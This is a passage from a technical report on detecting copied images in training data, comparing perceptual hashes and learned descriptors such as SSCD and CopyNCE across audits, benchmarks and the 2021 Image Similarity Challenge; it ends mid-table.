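Even a small shared element can make the hashes of unrelated images more similar. McKeown and Buchanan added a black border 30 pixels wide to a large set of photographs and compared random pairs of the bordered images. The average pHash distance fell from 49% to 43% of the bits. A small watermark reduced it to 47%, and at least one pair of watermarked photographs had identical hashes.

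Images with little detail also cause false matches, because the hash has little to record. An auditor can use PDQ's quality score to set these images aside. If a test is made of rendered text, the auditor should check how many images this removes before relying on the search.

### The audit of AICrowd's satellite images

Adimoolam and colleagues (first posted in 2023, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026) checked for duplicates in three collections of aerial and satellite images that researchers use to train and test models that outline buildings. Two had almost no duplicates. The third, from the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, has 280,741 training images, 60,317 validation images and 60,697 test images, and most of them are duplicates.

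The audit used 64-bit pHash and counted two images as copies only if their hashes were identical. Flips and rotations are common in AICrowd, and a plain pHash misses them, so Adimoolam and colleagues hashed each image in six versions: unchanged, rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and flipped horizontally and vertically. A flipped copy then has the same hash as one of the six. Software can do this step with very little computation. The PyPI package *pdqhash-python* computes the PDQ hashes of all rotations and flips in one pass, including a quarter turn combined with a flip, which the six versions leave out.

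| Images with a copy in the training set | Identical hash | Including flips and rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Training images (copy elsewhere in the set) | 59.19% | 89.55% |
| Validation images | 93.45% | 97.04% |
| Test images | 93.26% | 96.94% |

The paper's abstract says nearly 90% of the training images have identical copies, but its detailed results show that this figure includes flips and rotations. For the validation and test sets, the percentages in the last column are shares of all hashed versions (six per image), so the plain 93% is the clearer leakage rate. In the other direction, 33.92% of the training images have a copy in the validation set. After removing all repeats and then the training images that matched validation images, Adimoolam and colleagues had only 15,392 training images left.

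They repeated the plain search with an average hash and got almost the same rates. They then built a set of 10,000 images that included 5,000 deliberate copies, some exact and the rest flipped or rotated. Their pHash method missed two copies and raised no false alarms, whereas the average hash raised 664 false alarms. The test confirms that the pHash method finds the kinds of copy it was designed for, but the set contained no cropped or recoloured copies.

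The few matches in the two cleaner collections were false. In one, low-contrast views of water and grassland matched although they showed different places. In the other, the matches were blank images, a common by-product of satellite mapping.

To see whether the leak affected scores, Adimoolam and colleagues scored HiSup, a published model that outlines buildings, separately on test images with and without an exact copy in the training data. The main score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the predicted outlines match the true ones.

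| Test images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All | 79.4 |
| Seen in training | 79.7 |
| Not seen in training | 65.4 |

The gap is 14.3 points, but the overall score is almost the same as the score on seen images because few test images are unseen. Memorization may not account for the whole gap, since the unseen images could also be harder for other reasons. However, HiSup and another model, PolyWorld, also reproduced errors in the reference outlines of validation images. This is separate evidence of memorization, because the models could hardly have produced the same errors from the images alone.

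This was a capability test with full leakage, since the training images came with their building outlines. A safety test with image-only leakage would probably show a smaller gap, because the model would not have seen the right response.

### When to start with hashes

Hashes are a good first pass when the collection is large and the likely copies are resized, recompressed or flipped. Adimoolam and colleagues needed about 4 milliseconds to hash an image on eight processor cores. At that speed, one such machine could hash 407 million images in about 19 days. The 64-bit hashes would take up 3.3 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

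The results are also easy to explain. An auditor can show the two images and the number of bits that differ, and anyone with the same program can repeat the calculation. Checking a descriptor requires the neural network that produced it, and readers can rarely interpret the individual numbers in the descriptor.

Hashes also let organizations look for shared images without exchanging them. Davis and Rosen describe how Facebook sends other companies hashes of terrorist propaganda so those companies can remove the same material from their own services. The owner of a safety test could similarly send hashes of the test images to a model developer, who would search the training data and report any matches. This would suit tests with violent or private images, and training data that the developer wants to keep secret.

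The two sides would have to agree on a type of hash in advance, because converting existing hashes to another type requires the original images. They should also treat the hashes as sensitive. Ofcom cites research in which people recovered rough likenesses of images from the hashes alone.

Perceptual hashes work best when combined with a second method. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes removing duplicates from a large set of images for training image generators. Matching web addresses and pHashes removed about 19.7 million duplicates within individual sources and another 1.94 million between sources. A learned descriptor then removed 5.22 million that these methods had missed, about a fifth of the total, including flipped, cropped and recoloured copies.

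## Learned descriptors for copy detection

A perceptual hash follows a fixed algorithm, so it tolerates only the image changes that the algorithm ignores. A learned descriptor comes from a neural network trained on edited images, and the network's designers choose the edits. The best-known example is SSCD, the network that Aubin and colleagues used to find the copies their hashes had missed.

### Contrastive training

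Contrastive training needs no labels because a program generates the matching pairs itself. The program makes two altered versions of an ordinary image, then trains the network to give those two versions similar descriptors and to give versions of other images different ones.

SSCD builds on a method called SimCLR, which turns a batch of *N* images into 2*N* versions by random flips, crops, blurring and colour changes. For version *i* and its partner *j*, the training loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

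ℓ(*i*, *j*) = −log { exp[*s*(*i*, *j*)] / Σₖ exp[*s*(*i*, *k*)] }, where *s*(*i*, *j*) = cos(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) / τ

This is the InfoNCE loss, where *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the descriptors of the two versions and cos is cosine similarity. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum runs over every version *k* in the batch except *i*, including its partner *j*. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when *i* is much more similar to its partner than to the other versions. Training averages the loss over all pairs of partners, in both directions.

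Suppose a batch has two images, with two versions of each. One version of the exam-paper photograph has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner, and 0.7 and 0.1 with the two versions of the other image. With τ = 0.05, the fraction is about 0.88 and the loss about 0.13. If training lowers the 0.7 to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.002, but lowering the 0.1 changes almost nothing. Training therefore mostly separates unrelated images that look alike, which a copy detector is most likely to confuse. Larger batches contain more of these images, and SSCD trains on 4,096 images at a time.

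### From SimCLR to SSCD

SimCLR trains a network to match altered versions of the same image, but only as a way to learn general-purpose features for tasks such as classification. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to make matching itself the goal.

SSCD trains on edited copies of images. It blurs half of them much more strongly than SimCLR does, rotates 10%, writes text on 10%, adds emoji to 20% and applies JPEG compression to 20%. Another 5% combine two images. Half of these blend the two pixel by pixel (mixup), and half paste a rectangle from one into the other (CutMix), which imitates a collage. A mixed image has more than one true match, so the loss for each match omits the others from its denominator to avoid pushing true matches apart.

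The next change is to the pooling. SSCD's main network, a ResNet-50, produces 2,048 features, each with a grid of values for different parts of the image. SimCLR averages each grid. SSCD takes a generalized mean, known as GeM pooling:

GeM(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = [(*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average, and as *p* grows it approaches the maximum. SSCD uses *p* = 3, which gives more weight than the average does to a feature that is strong in only one part of the picture. For example, the values 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an average of 2 and a generalized mean of about 3.2.

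SSCD's final linear layer reduces the 2,048 pooled values to a 512-number descriptor. SSCD keeps this layer after training, whereas SimCLR discards the two-layer network it has at the same point. The descriptor detects copies better than the pooled values do.

The most important change is an extra term in the loss. Pizzi and colleagues found that SimCLR, when trained to output 512 numbers, used only about 256 dimensions of the available space. They therefore added an entropy term, called KoLeo after the estimator it comes from, that spreads descriptors out:

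*L*(KoLeo) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log minⱼ ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖

For each image *i*, the minimum selects the closest descriptor *z*ⱼ from a different original, at distance ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖. The logarithm makes the push between descriptors strongest when they are close together. Moving the nearest neighbour from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 lowers that image's term by 0.69, while moving it from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers it by only 0.10. The full loss is InfoNCE plus λ times this term, with λ = 30. When λ exceeded 40, training became unstable and tended to spread the descriptors evenly without keeping copies together.

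Even spacing between descriptors matters when an auditor applies one threshold to a whole corpus. If descriptors of product photographs, for example, crowd together, unrelated products will pass a threshold that works well for landscapes. *FineVision* also uses SSCD to measure how varied a dataset's images are, and cites the comparability of its distances as a reason.

### Normalizing scores against background images

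Even with the entropy term, some images resemble many others. Score normalization corrects for this by comparing each query with a set of background images that have nothing to do with the search. With the settings that Pizzi and colleagues recommend, the adjusted score is

*ŝ*(*q*, *r*) = *s*(*q*, *r*) − β · [*s*(*q*, *b*₁) + *s*(*q*, *b*₂) + *s*(*q*, *b*₃)] / 3

where *s* is now plain cosine similarity, *q* is the query, *r* is the image it may match, *b*₁ to *b*₃ are the three background images most similar to the query, and β = 1.

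Suppose a test image of black text on white has a similarity of 0.85 to a training image and an average similarity of 0.80 to its nearest background images. Its adjusted score is the difference, 0.05. A beach photograph with a similarity of 0.70 to a training image and 0.25 to the background has an adjusted score of 0.45, so it ranks above the text image after adjustment despite its lower original similarity.

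The adjustment works with ordinary search software. The auditor appends the negative of the subtracted amount to the query's descriptor and a 1 to each descriptor it is compared with, so the inner product of the two vectors is the adjusted score.

Normalization can also hide real matches if the query resembles the background images. In a contamination audit, the background set must not contain copies of the test images, since a copy there would cancel a match in the training data. This rules out using an unfiltered sample of the training corpus as the background.

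### What each change contributed

Pizzi and colleagues added their changes to SimCLR one at a time and tested each version on DISC21, the collection of edited images that Douze and colleagues built. They measured micro average precision, which reaches 100 only if every true copy scores above every false pair. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Plain score | With normalization |
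|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, 128-number output | 9.4 | 17.3 |
| GeM pooling | 11.1 | 18.8 |
| Stronger blur | 14.1 | 26.0 |
| Temperature 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 26.0 | 41.5 |
| 512-number output | 27.5 | 43.5 |
| Linear final layer | 33.0 | 51.6 |
| Entropy term | 50.4 | 64.5 |
| Rotation, text, emoji and JPEG edits | 55.5 | 71.0 |
| Mixed images | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| Training on DISC21 images instead of ImageNet | 61.5 | 72.5 |

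The entropy term adds the most, 17.4 points, and the lower temperature adds the second most, 11.9. Mixed images add little. When Pizzi and colleagues repeated one training run five times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so even the small gains are probably not due to chance.

The paper's headline gain for SSCD over SimCLR is 48 points, from 13.1 to 61.5. The 13.1 is for SimCLR's pooled features, which score higher than its 128-number output. Part of the gain comes from training on images from the same collection as the test images. When both methods are trained on ImageNet, the gain is about 44 points. The edits added during training also resemble those in DISC21, although SSCD reached 50.4 before it had trained on any of the added edits.

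With both networks trained on ImageNet, SSCD ranked the true original first for 78% of the edited images, compared with 39% for SimCLR. SimCLR succeeded where SSCD failed in only 0.3% of cases. SimCLR often matched blurry images to other blurry images, or grainy ones to other grainy ones.

### Similar in meaning or copied from one original

CLIP is also trained contrastively, but it pairs each image with its caption. Two people's photographs of a dog on a beach have similar captions, so training draws their descriptors together. This is useful for searching by subject, but a copy detector should give the two photographs clearly different descriptors. DINOv2 learns from images alone, but it is also designed to produce general-purpose features, and it tends to give similar descriptors to images of the same kind of scene or object.

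Copy detection and classification place conflicting demands on a descriptor. When Pizzi and colleagues increased the weight of the entropy term in SimCLR, copy detection improved but ImageNet classification accuracy fell. Giving all photographs of dogs similar descriptors helps a classifier, but makes it harder to distinguish a copy of one photograph from a different photograph of a dog.

| Descriptor | What training brings together | What tends to score as similar | Example of use in an audit |
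|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | An image and its caption | Images of the same subject | *CORE*, to look for overlap with misinformation benchmarks |
| DINOv2 | Different views of one image, for general use | Images of the same kind of scene or object | Aubin and colleagues, to look for unsafe images |
| SSCD | Edited versions of one image | Images from the same original, and some close lookalikes | *FineVision*, *ViCLIP-OT*, and Aubin and colleagues, to find copies |

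The two different dogs among *CORE*'s top pairs are the kind of match one would expect from CLIP. But similarity of meaning helped Aubin and colleagues, who wanted to find more images like those in a small explicit set, so they inspected the 100 nearest neighbours by DINOv2 descriptor.

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni compared these descriptors on product photographs. They edited 2,000 photographs in 35 ways and searched for the originals among 98,985 images. They set each method's threshold so that about one in ten million comparisons between unrelated images would pass.

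| Method | Original ranked first | Original ranked first and above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ (perceptual hash) | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| DINOv2, small | 87.7% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, base | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| SSCD | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| Winner of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge | 91.9% | 75.5% |

CLIP ranked the original first almost as often as DINOv2 did. But it also gives unrelated products high scores, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them excludes most of the copies too. CLIP can therefore produce a useful shortlist for people to review, but it is a poor basis for an automatic count.

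Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested 1,000 other photographs of the same products. At a somewhat looser threshold, SSCD wrongly matched 0.7% of them, compared with 0.3% for the base DINOv2 and 0.2% for OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP's lower rate does not make it the better copy detector, because the threshold that excluded these photographs also rejected most true copies. The test is also fairly easy if the product photographs show different angles. Two photographs of a desk taken a moment apart would be harder to separate. Pizzi and colleagues acknowledge that SSCD may match different photographs of the same landmark.

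NDEC, a version of DISC21 with added lookalikes, is a harder test. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (Kim, Woo and Nang, 2024) reports a plain score of 42.4 for SSCD on NDEC, against 61.5 on DISC21. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, scored at most 18.1. Training for copies clearly helps with lookalikes but leaves many errors.

SSCD learns to ignore added words, so images that share a template can match even if their text differs. Aubin and colleagues found a similarity of 0.92 between two bar charts with unrelated titles and data, and 0.91 between two quotation cards with the same portrait but different quotations. A perceptual hash distinguished the charts but not the cards. An auditor should therefore also compare the text in the images when safety tests are made of memes or rendered instructions.

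### Smaller descriptors

An SSCD descriptor takes up 2,048 bytes if each of its 512 numbers uses 32 bits. Descriptors for 407 million images would need about 834 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 gigabytes for 64-bit hashes.

Kim and colleagues developed RDCD to produce shorter descriptors with a smaller network, which is trained with SSCD as the teacher. For each training image, the small network learns to reproduce the pattern of similarities that SSCD computes between that image and a stored set of others. Another loss term pushes each image's descriptor away from that of the most similar image that is not a copy.

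| Length of descriptor | Small network trained by SSCD's method | RDCD |
|---|---|---|
| 64 numbers | 38.2 | 43.9 |
| 128 numbers | 43.5 | 50.0 |
| 256 numbers | 46.0 | 52.7 |

These are plain DISC21 scores, and full-size SSCD gets 61.5. The 64-number version would reduce the 834 gigabytes to about 104, but it scores nearly 18 points lower.

Another way to save space is to turn a descriptor into bits, as NeuralHash does. Kazempourradi and colleagues used random planes to reduce the small DINOv2 descriptor to 256 bits. At their strict threshold, detection fell from 61.2% to 51.9%, slightly below the 54.6% that PDQ reached with flips and quarter turns included. But the 256-bit version ranked the original first for 83% of edited images, compared with 62% for PDQ, so it would produce a better shortlist of the same size.

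### Checking matches by local regions

A descriptor summarizes the whole image, so it can miss a copy that fills only a small part of a collage. It also doesn't show which parts of two images match. Auditors can therefore use descriptors to shortlist images and then compare them region by region.

The traditional method uses local features. The SIFT algorithm finds small, distinctive spots in each image, such as corners, and describes the pixels around them. Similar spots in the two images are paired, and a procedure called RANSAC looks for the one geometric change, such as a shift, rotation or scaling, that fits the most pairs. The pairs that fit are called inliers. Many inliers are good evidence that the images share a region.

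Kazempourradi and colleagues added this check to a search with the small DINOv2 descriptor. They counted how often each procedure reported a false match for 26,820 edited versions of products that were not in the collection.

| Procedure | Copies detected | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor alone, strict threshold | 61.2% | 180 |
| Slightly looser threshold, at least 12 inliers | 60.4% | 104 |
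| Much looser threshold, at least 12 inliers | 79.3% | 4,390 |
| Slightly looser threshold, at least 278 inliers | 20.6% | 0 |

The geometric check removed some false matches, but it did not improve detection at the same level of false matches. Many of the remaining errors involved one design on several products, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones. A geometric check confirms these matches because the images do share a region.

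This matters less in a contamination audit. Kazempourradi and colleagues wanted to identify a particular product, so they counted matches on shared artwork as errors. An auditor would want to know if a training image and a test image share artwork from one original, so the third row may be the most useful, provided someone has time to review the extra matches.

Newer systems train a network to compare images. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie et al., 2026) distinguishes a descriptor, which processes each image separately, from a matcher, which takes two images and predicts whether one is a copy of the other. Its method, CopyNCE, tracks where each pixel goes during an edit. If a patch of the edited image overlaps four patches of the original by 12%, 20%, 20% and 48%, the matcher learns to distribute its similarity scores across those four patches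 in the same proportions.

At the same network and image size, the CopyNCE matcher scored 83.5 on DISC21 and the CopyNCE descriptor scored 70.5. Using higher resolution and comparing several crops raised the matcher's score to 88.7. On NDEC, a matcher built from two networks scored 72.5 and SSCD scored 42.4, which suggests that comparing patches directly helps to reject lookalikes. However, a matcher has to process every pair of images, so it is practical only for a shortlist of candidates.

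Scanned documents also benefit from a second stage, since two letters can have the same layout but different words. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) used a filter-and-refine search on a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages and found that about 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

### Is SSCD still the usual choice?

SSCD remains the usual choice for finding copies in training data, though it is no longer the most accurate descriptor. *FineVision* used it for its contamination check in 2025, and Aubin and colleagues used it in 2026 on a pool of well over 100 million images. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which describes a Vietnamese image-text model, used it to check three sets of evaluation images. This check found near-duplicates in the training data for 401 of 558 test images in KTVIC, a captioning dataset, and for none of the 3,600 images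 in Crossmodal-3600.

SSCD is appealing partly because the model is public and fast, and others have already computed descriptors with it. *FineVision* released SSCD descriptors for its 66 test sets, and Aubin and colleagues released them for their whole dataset. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured SSCD at 2.7 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor. At that speed, 407 million images would take about 13 days. The 2021 challenge winner needed 8.3 milliseconds per image, or about 39 days for the same number of images.

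CopyNCE is the strongest newer descriptor in these comparisons. Its advantage over SSCD depends on how the auditor uses the scores:

| Descriptor | Plain DISC21 score | Normalized DISC21 score | Recall at 90% precision, plain | Recall at 90% precision, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 61.5 | 72.5 | 38.3% | 63.1% |
| CopyNCE | 70.5 | 72.6 | 63.6% | 68.4% |

*FineVision*, *ViCLIP-OT* and Aubin and colleagues all applied thresholds to cosine similarity. CopyNCE's lead over SSCD is largest without score normalization, so an auditor starting from scratch should consider it. With normalization, the two models have nearly equal average precision, and switching to CopyNCE would mean giving up the SSCD descriptors that already exist.

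Scores on DISC21 probably exaggerate the advantage of descriptors trained on its images. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured an average precision of 79.5 for SSCD and 44.4 for the small DINOv2 on their DISC21 subset, but 76.3 and 70.3 on product photographs. The size of this gap matters to companies because DISC21 is limited to non-commercial use and the SSCD weights trained on it have no licence of their own, whereas DINOv2 has a permissive licence.

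### Choosing a method

Descriptors from different models are not comparable, so an auditor who has only stored descriptors must process the test images with the model and image preparation that produced those descriptors. Local features and matchers need the images themselves. The corpus sizes below are rough guides based on storage and computing time.

| Corpus size | Expected edits | What is available | Suggested method |
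|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Resizing, recompression, flips | Images | Perceptual hash, with flipped and rotated versions |
| Any | Resizing, recompression | Stored hashes only | The same hash program, run on the test images |
| Up to hundreds of millions | Crops, recolouring, added text or emoji | Images | Perceptual hash, then SSCD or CopyNCE |
| Up to hundreds of millions | Crops, recolouring, added text or emoji | Stored SSCD descriptors only | The same SSCD model, run on the test images; matches remain provisional |
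| Any | Crops, recolouring | Stored CLIP or DINOv2 descriptors only | A shortlist from those descriptors; SSCD if the listed images can be obtained |
| Billions | Crops, recolouring | Images, but limited storage | RDCD or a 256-bit descriptor, then SSCD on the shortlist |
| Up to about a million | Collages, small pasted regions | Images | SSCD on whole images and crops with a loose threshold, then local features or a matcher |
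| Any | New words in a shared template | Images | SSCD, then a comparison of the text in each matched pair |

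## Which image changes defeat the detectors, and what the competitions showed

If a search finds no copies, either there are none or the detector missed them. To judge which is more likely, an auditor needs to know which edits the detector can handle. Most of the evidence comes from a competition that Facebook AI (now Meta AI) ran in 2021 and from harder tests that other researchers built later. These tests mostly use ordinary photographs, so their results may not hold for the images in safety evaluations.

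### The 2021 Image Similarity Challenge

Participants received a set of query images and had to find which ones were edited copies of pictures in a collection of one million. Douze and colleagues built the dataset, DISC21, in four parts:

| Part | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 1,000,000 | Unedited images to search |
| Training set | 1,000,000 | Similar unedited images for training detectors |
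| Development queries | 50,000 | 10,000 edited copies of reference images; 40,000 images with no match |
| Final queries | 50,000 | The same proportions, with harder edits |

The queries with no match are also edited, so signs of editing don't reveal which queries are copies. About 95% of the source images are Flickr photographs without identifiable people. The rest show the faces of paid actors, and the organisers swapped the faces in about half of these so that face recognition would help little.

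*Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) reports that software made about 60% of the edits and people made the rest. The software added text and emoji, changed colours, blurred, compressed, cropped, rotated and flipped images, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. It also placed some inside a social media app's interface to imitate a screenshot. Eleven people made the manual edits in the image editor GIMP, spending about three minutes on each image.

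The best entries scored above 90 out of 100 on the development queries, so the organisers made the edits harder for the final queries. They added vertical flips, stripes and collages, and had editors photograph some pictures from a screen or a printout. They also combined more edits in a single image. Of the software-edited final queries, 2,340 had four edits and only 132 had one.

The challenge had two tracks. In the descriptor track, participants reduced each image to a vector of at most 256 numbers, and the organisers compared images by the Euclidean distance between their vectors. The matching track allowed any method, including direct comparison of two images.

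DISC21's edits are harsher than most that circulate online, so a detector that scores low on it may still find most real copies. But its reference images are unedited, which makes matching easier than in a contamination audit, where the training image and the test image may both be edited versions of a third image. DISC21 also has few pictures of text, while some safety tests consist entirely of them.

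### Micro average precision

The challenge ranked entries by micro average precision, the same measure as the DISC21 scores for SSCD and CopyNCE. To compute it, the organisers pool the pairs that a detector returns for all queries and sort them by the detector's confidence. The score is

μAP = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) · Δ*r*(*i*)

where *p*(*i*) is the precision among the first *i* pairs and Δ*r*(*i*) is the amount by which pair *i* raises recall. A false pair contributes nothing and lowers the precision of every pair after it.

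Suppose three queries have a copy in the collection and a detector returns five pairs:

| Position | Confidence | True copy? | Precision so far | Rise in recall | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.90 | No | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | Yes | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.70 | No | 2/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.60 | Yes | 3/5 | 1/3 | 0.200 |

The contributions add up to 0.756, or 75.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. If the detector had not returned the last pair, the score would be 55.6. If both false pairs had come last, it would be 100.

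If the two false pairs belong to queries with no copy, each true copy is the top result for its own query, so the detector would get a perfect score on a measure that scored each query separately. Its micro average precision is lower because no single threshold separates the true pairs from the false ones.

### The winning entries

Lu and colleagues list the leading published entries on the final queries, together with CopyNCE:

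| Track | Entry | Micro average precision | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | lyakaap (winner) | 63.5 | 55.4% |
| Descriptor | S-square | 59.1 | 50.9% |
| Descriptor | VisionForce | 57.9 | 48.9% |
| Descriptor | CopyNCE (2026) | 65.8 | 61.0% |
| Matching | VisionForce (winner) | 83.3 | 73.1% |
| Matching | separate | 82.9 | 79.2% |
| Matching | imgFp | 76.8 | 67.2% |
| Matching | CopyNCE (2026) | 85.6 | 80.0% |

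Another entry, titanshield, scored highest in the descriptor track, but its creators did not publish their method.

Shuhei Yokoo built the lyakaap entry and describes it in *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction* (2021). Yokoo trained a network to match a heavily edited version of each image to a lightly edited one. After training, the method moves each descriptor away from those of similar but unrelated training images, which builds the effect of score normalization into the descriptor.

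*D²LV* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the VisionForce entry that won the matching track. The entry combines 33 networks, made by training each of three designs 11 times on different sets of edits. It crops regions from each image and uses an object detector to find pictures pasted inside other pictures. It then compares whole queries with parts of reference images, and parts of queries with whole reference images, and keeps the highest similarity.

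With this approach, VisionForce needed about 900 gigabytes of storage for the million reference images, compared with about 1 gigabyte for a descriptor track entry. At VisionForce's rate, a corpus of 407 million images would need about 366 terabytes.

An auditor who wants few false alarms might prefer the method from the runner-up team, separate, which found 79% of the copies at 90% precision, against 73% for VisionForce. One of the method's networks takes two images side by side and predicts whether they match.

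Accuracy has improved only slightly since 2021, but the best methods now need much less computation. On the development queries, CopyNCE's best score was 88.7 with one small network, while VisionForce scored 88.6 with 33 networks. A follow-up challenge in 2023 covered copied video, and researchers still use DISC21 to compare methods for still images.

### Edits that the winners missed

Papakipos and colleagues estimated how much each of 31 automatic edits hurt the entries' performance. They scored each query that had a true match as 1 divided by the rank of that match, so a copy ranked first scores 1 and a copy ranked second scores 0.5. They then fitted a model in which each edit subtracts a fixed penalty from this score. The model is crude because the damage also depends on the image and the strength of the edit.

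The hardest edits were generally those that placed the source picture on top of an unrelated image. Severe crops were also difficult. VisionForce found the source picture about half the time when 6% to 12% of its area remained, and about 80% of the time when it covered less than 20% of a larger image. Descriptor track entries, which compare one vector per image, did worse on pictures inserted into other images.

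Flips and rotations had little effect on most entries, but VisionForce was weak on vertical flips and two other teams struggled with rotations, probably because they had not trained on these edits.

Each additional edit hurt detection more than the one before. The entries that Papakipos and colleagues compared differed by less than 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale when images had few edits, but by more than 0.2 when they had many. A test with only single edits can therefore make a weak detector look nearly as good as a strong one.

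False matches often showed the same face or object from a slightly different angle. All the entries scored lower on faces than on other images, partly because the face images are video frames and many look alike.

Some final queries had small pixel changes designed to confuse neural networks. These were among the milder edits because such changes work mainly against the network they were designed for. Someone can also alter an image to evade perceptual hashes, so finding no match does not rule out a deliberately hidden copy.

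### Look-alikes that are not copies

Before releasing DISC21, the organisers removed the most obvious look-alikes from the reference set. Wang, Sun and Yang (2022), in *A Benchmark and Asymmetrical-Similarity Learning for Practical Image Copy Detection*, argue that this makes DISC21 too easy. Their benchmark, NDEC, combines 25,000 DISC21 queries, of which 5,009 have a true match, with 24,252 look-alikes from OpenImages. To find the look-alikes, they used an existing descriptor to select 50,000 candidates, and two annotators spent about five days removing the real copies.

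Scores fall sharply for every method tested:

| Method | DISC21 | NDEC |
|---|---|---|
| VisionForce, matching track | 90.1 | 58.9 |
| imgFp | 84.6 | 45.6 |
| lyakaap | 77.4 | 54.3 |
| S-square | 75.8 | 52.0 |
| VisionForce, descriptor track | 72.7 | 42.1 |
| SSCD | 61.5 | 42.4 |

The SSCD figures come from Kim and colleagues, and the other figures come from Wang, Sun and Yang. SSCD loses 19 points, fewer than any of the challenge entries, but it started from a lower score.

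A modest number of look-alike images can cause much of the drop in a detector's score. Wang, Sun and Yang added look-alikes in four equal batches to a test of a simple detector. The first batch cut its score from 72.4 to 58.4, and the other three together reduced it to 47.0. They also found that 2,173 of the 5,009 highest-scoring pairs from the VisionForce matching entry were false.

ASL reduces false pairs by using the length of each image's descriptor vector as well as its direction. It trains a network to give longer vectors to images with more content. If the query's vector is longer than the reference's, the query is unlikely to be a crop of the reference, so ASL rejects the pair. Adding ASL to VisionForce cut false pairs from 2,173 to 583, but it also cut true pairs from 2,836 to 2,227.

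In ASL, Wang, Sun and Yang count a crop as a copy of the full picture, but not the full picture as a copy of the crop. This rule could mislead a contamination audit. An auditor wants to find both, because either way the training and test images come from the same original. Some of the example look-alikes from NDEC's training set are full pictures of this kind, and the annotators chose the test queries by the same procedure. The benchmark may therefore penalize a detector for some matches that an auditor would want.

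Even so, most of the difficulty is probably real. CopyNCE has the highest micro average precision on NDEC of the methods Lu and colleagues compare, but it finds only 36.8% of the copies at 90% precision. On the final challenge queries, it finds 78.2% without extra tuning.

### Edits that were not in the training data

Researchers usually train copy detectors on many of the same kinds of edits that appear in the test. *AnyPattern* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 90 kinds of edits for training and 10 other kinds for testing. The training set has 10 million images, made from 100,000 DISC21 pictures. The test set has 25,000 queries, of which 5,000 are copies made with combinations of the 10 unseen edits.

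| Training of SSCD | Score on unseen edits |
|---|---|
| A small set of edits | 14.2 |
| The 90 AnyPattern edits | 39.8 |
| The 90 edits, plus examples of the unseen edits at search time | 53.9 |

The three other copy detectors had similar scores in all three settings, and CLIP scored below 10. More varied training helps, but a large gap remains. When trained on the 90 edits, SSCD scored 77.5 on edits of those same kinds.

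The last row uses ImageStacker, which gives the network an example of an original image and its edited copy alongside each query. The network can then adapt to a new edit without further training. Fine-tuning on the new edits is an alternative, but it can make the detector worse at edits it already handles. Fine-tuning Wang and colleagues' baseline detector on 200,000 images raised its score on the new edits to 67.5 but lowered its score on the original 90 edits from 79.4 to 20.1.

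An auditor should therefore test the detector on edits likely to appear in the corpus, including new ones such as a recent meme format or app filter. This takes little work, since the auditor only has to apply the edits to some of the test images, add the results to a sample of the training data, and count how many the detector finds.

### Three general encoders on Flickr30k

SSCD was trained to find copies, but large datasets often come with descriptors from more general networks. To choose one of these networks, Ramos and colleagues compared DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They edited 5,000 photographs picked at random from Flickr30k and used each network to search for the originals among all 31,783 images in the dataset. They scored each network by the share of edited images for which the original ranked first.

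Some edits flipped the image vertically or horizontally, rotated it by 45, 135, 225 or 315 degrees, or cropped 20, 50 or 100 pixels from every side. Others blurred the image, added noise, shrank it to 128 or 256 pixels, turned it grey, inverted its colours, or tinted it red, green or blue.

All three networks found every unedited photograph. DINOv2 did best on colour changes but poorly on flips, rotations and crops. CLIP did well on crops, horizontal flips, noise and resizing. It beat the ResNet on colour changes, blur, noise and resizing. Ramos and colleagues chose CLIP because crops and geometric changes are the most common differences between copies in separate datasets, and because LAION already supplies CLIP descriptors.

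Some of these results may not hold for a large corpus, because a search among 400 million photographs has far more look-alikes to confuse the detector than one among 31,783. Most of the edited photographs also fell below the thresholds that Ramos and colleagues later used. The test did not include added text, collages or screenshots, which are common in memes and in safety tests.

### Which method handles which edit

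The table below lists the measured results for four methods. A dash means that none of the tests cited here gives a separate result.

| Edit | Perceptual hash (pHash) | CLIP | DINOv2 | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Typical 96-pixel thumbnail is 2 bits from the original | Good | – | – |
| Crops | Can fail | Good | Weak | Finds examples |
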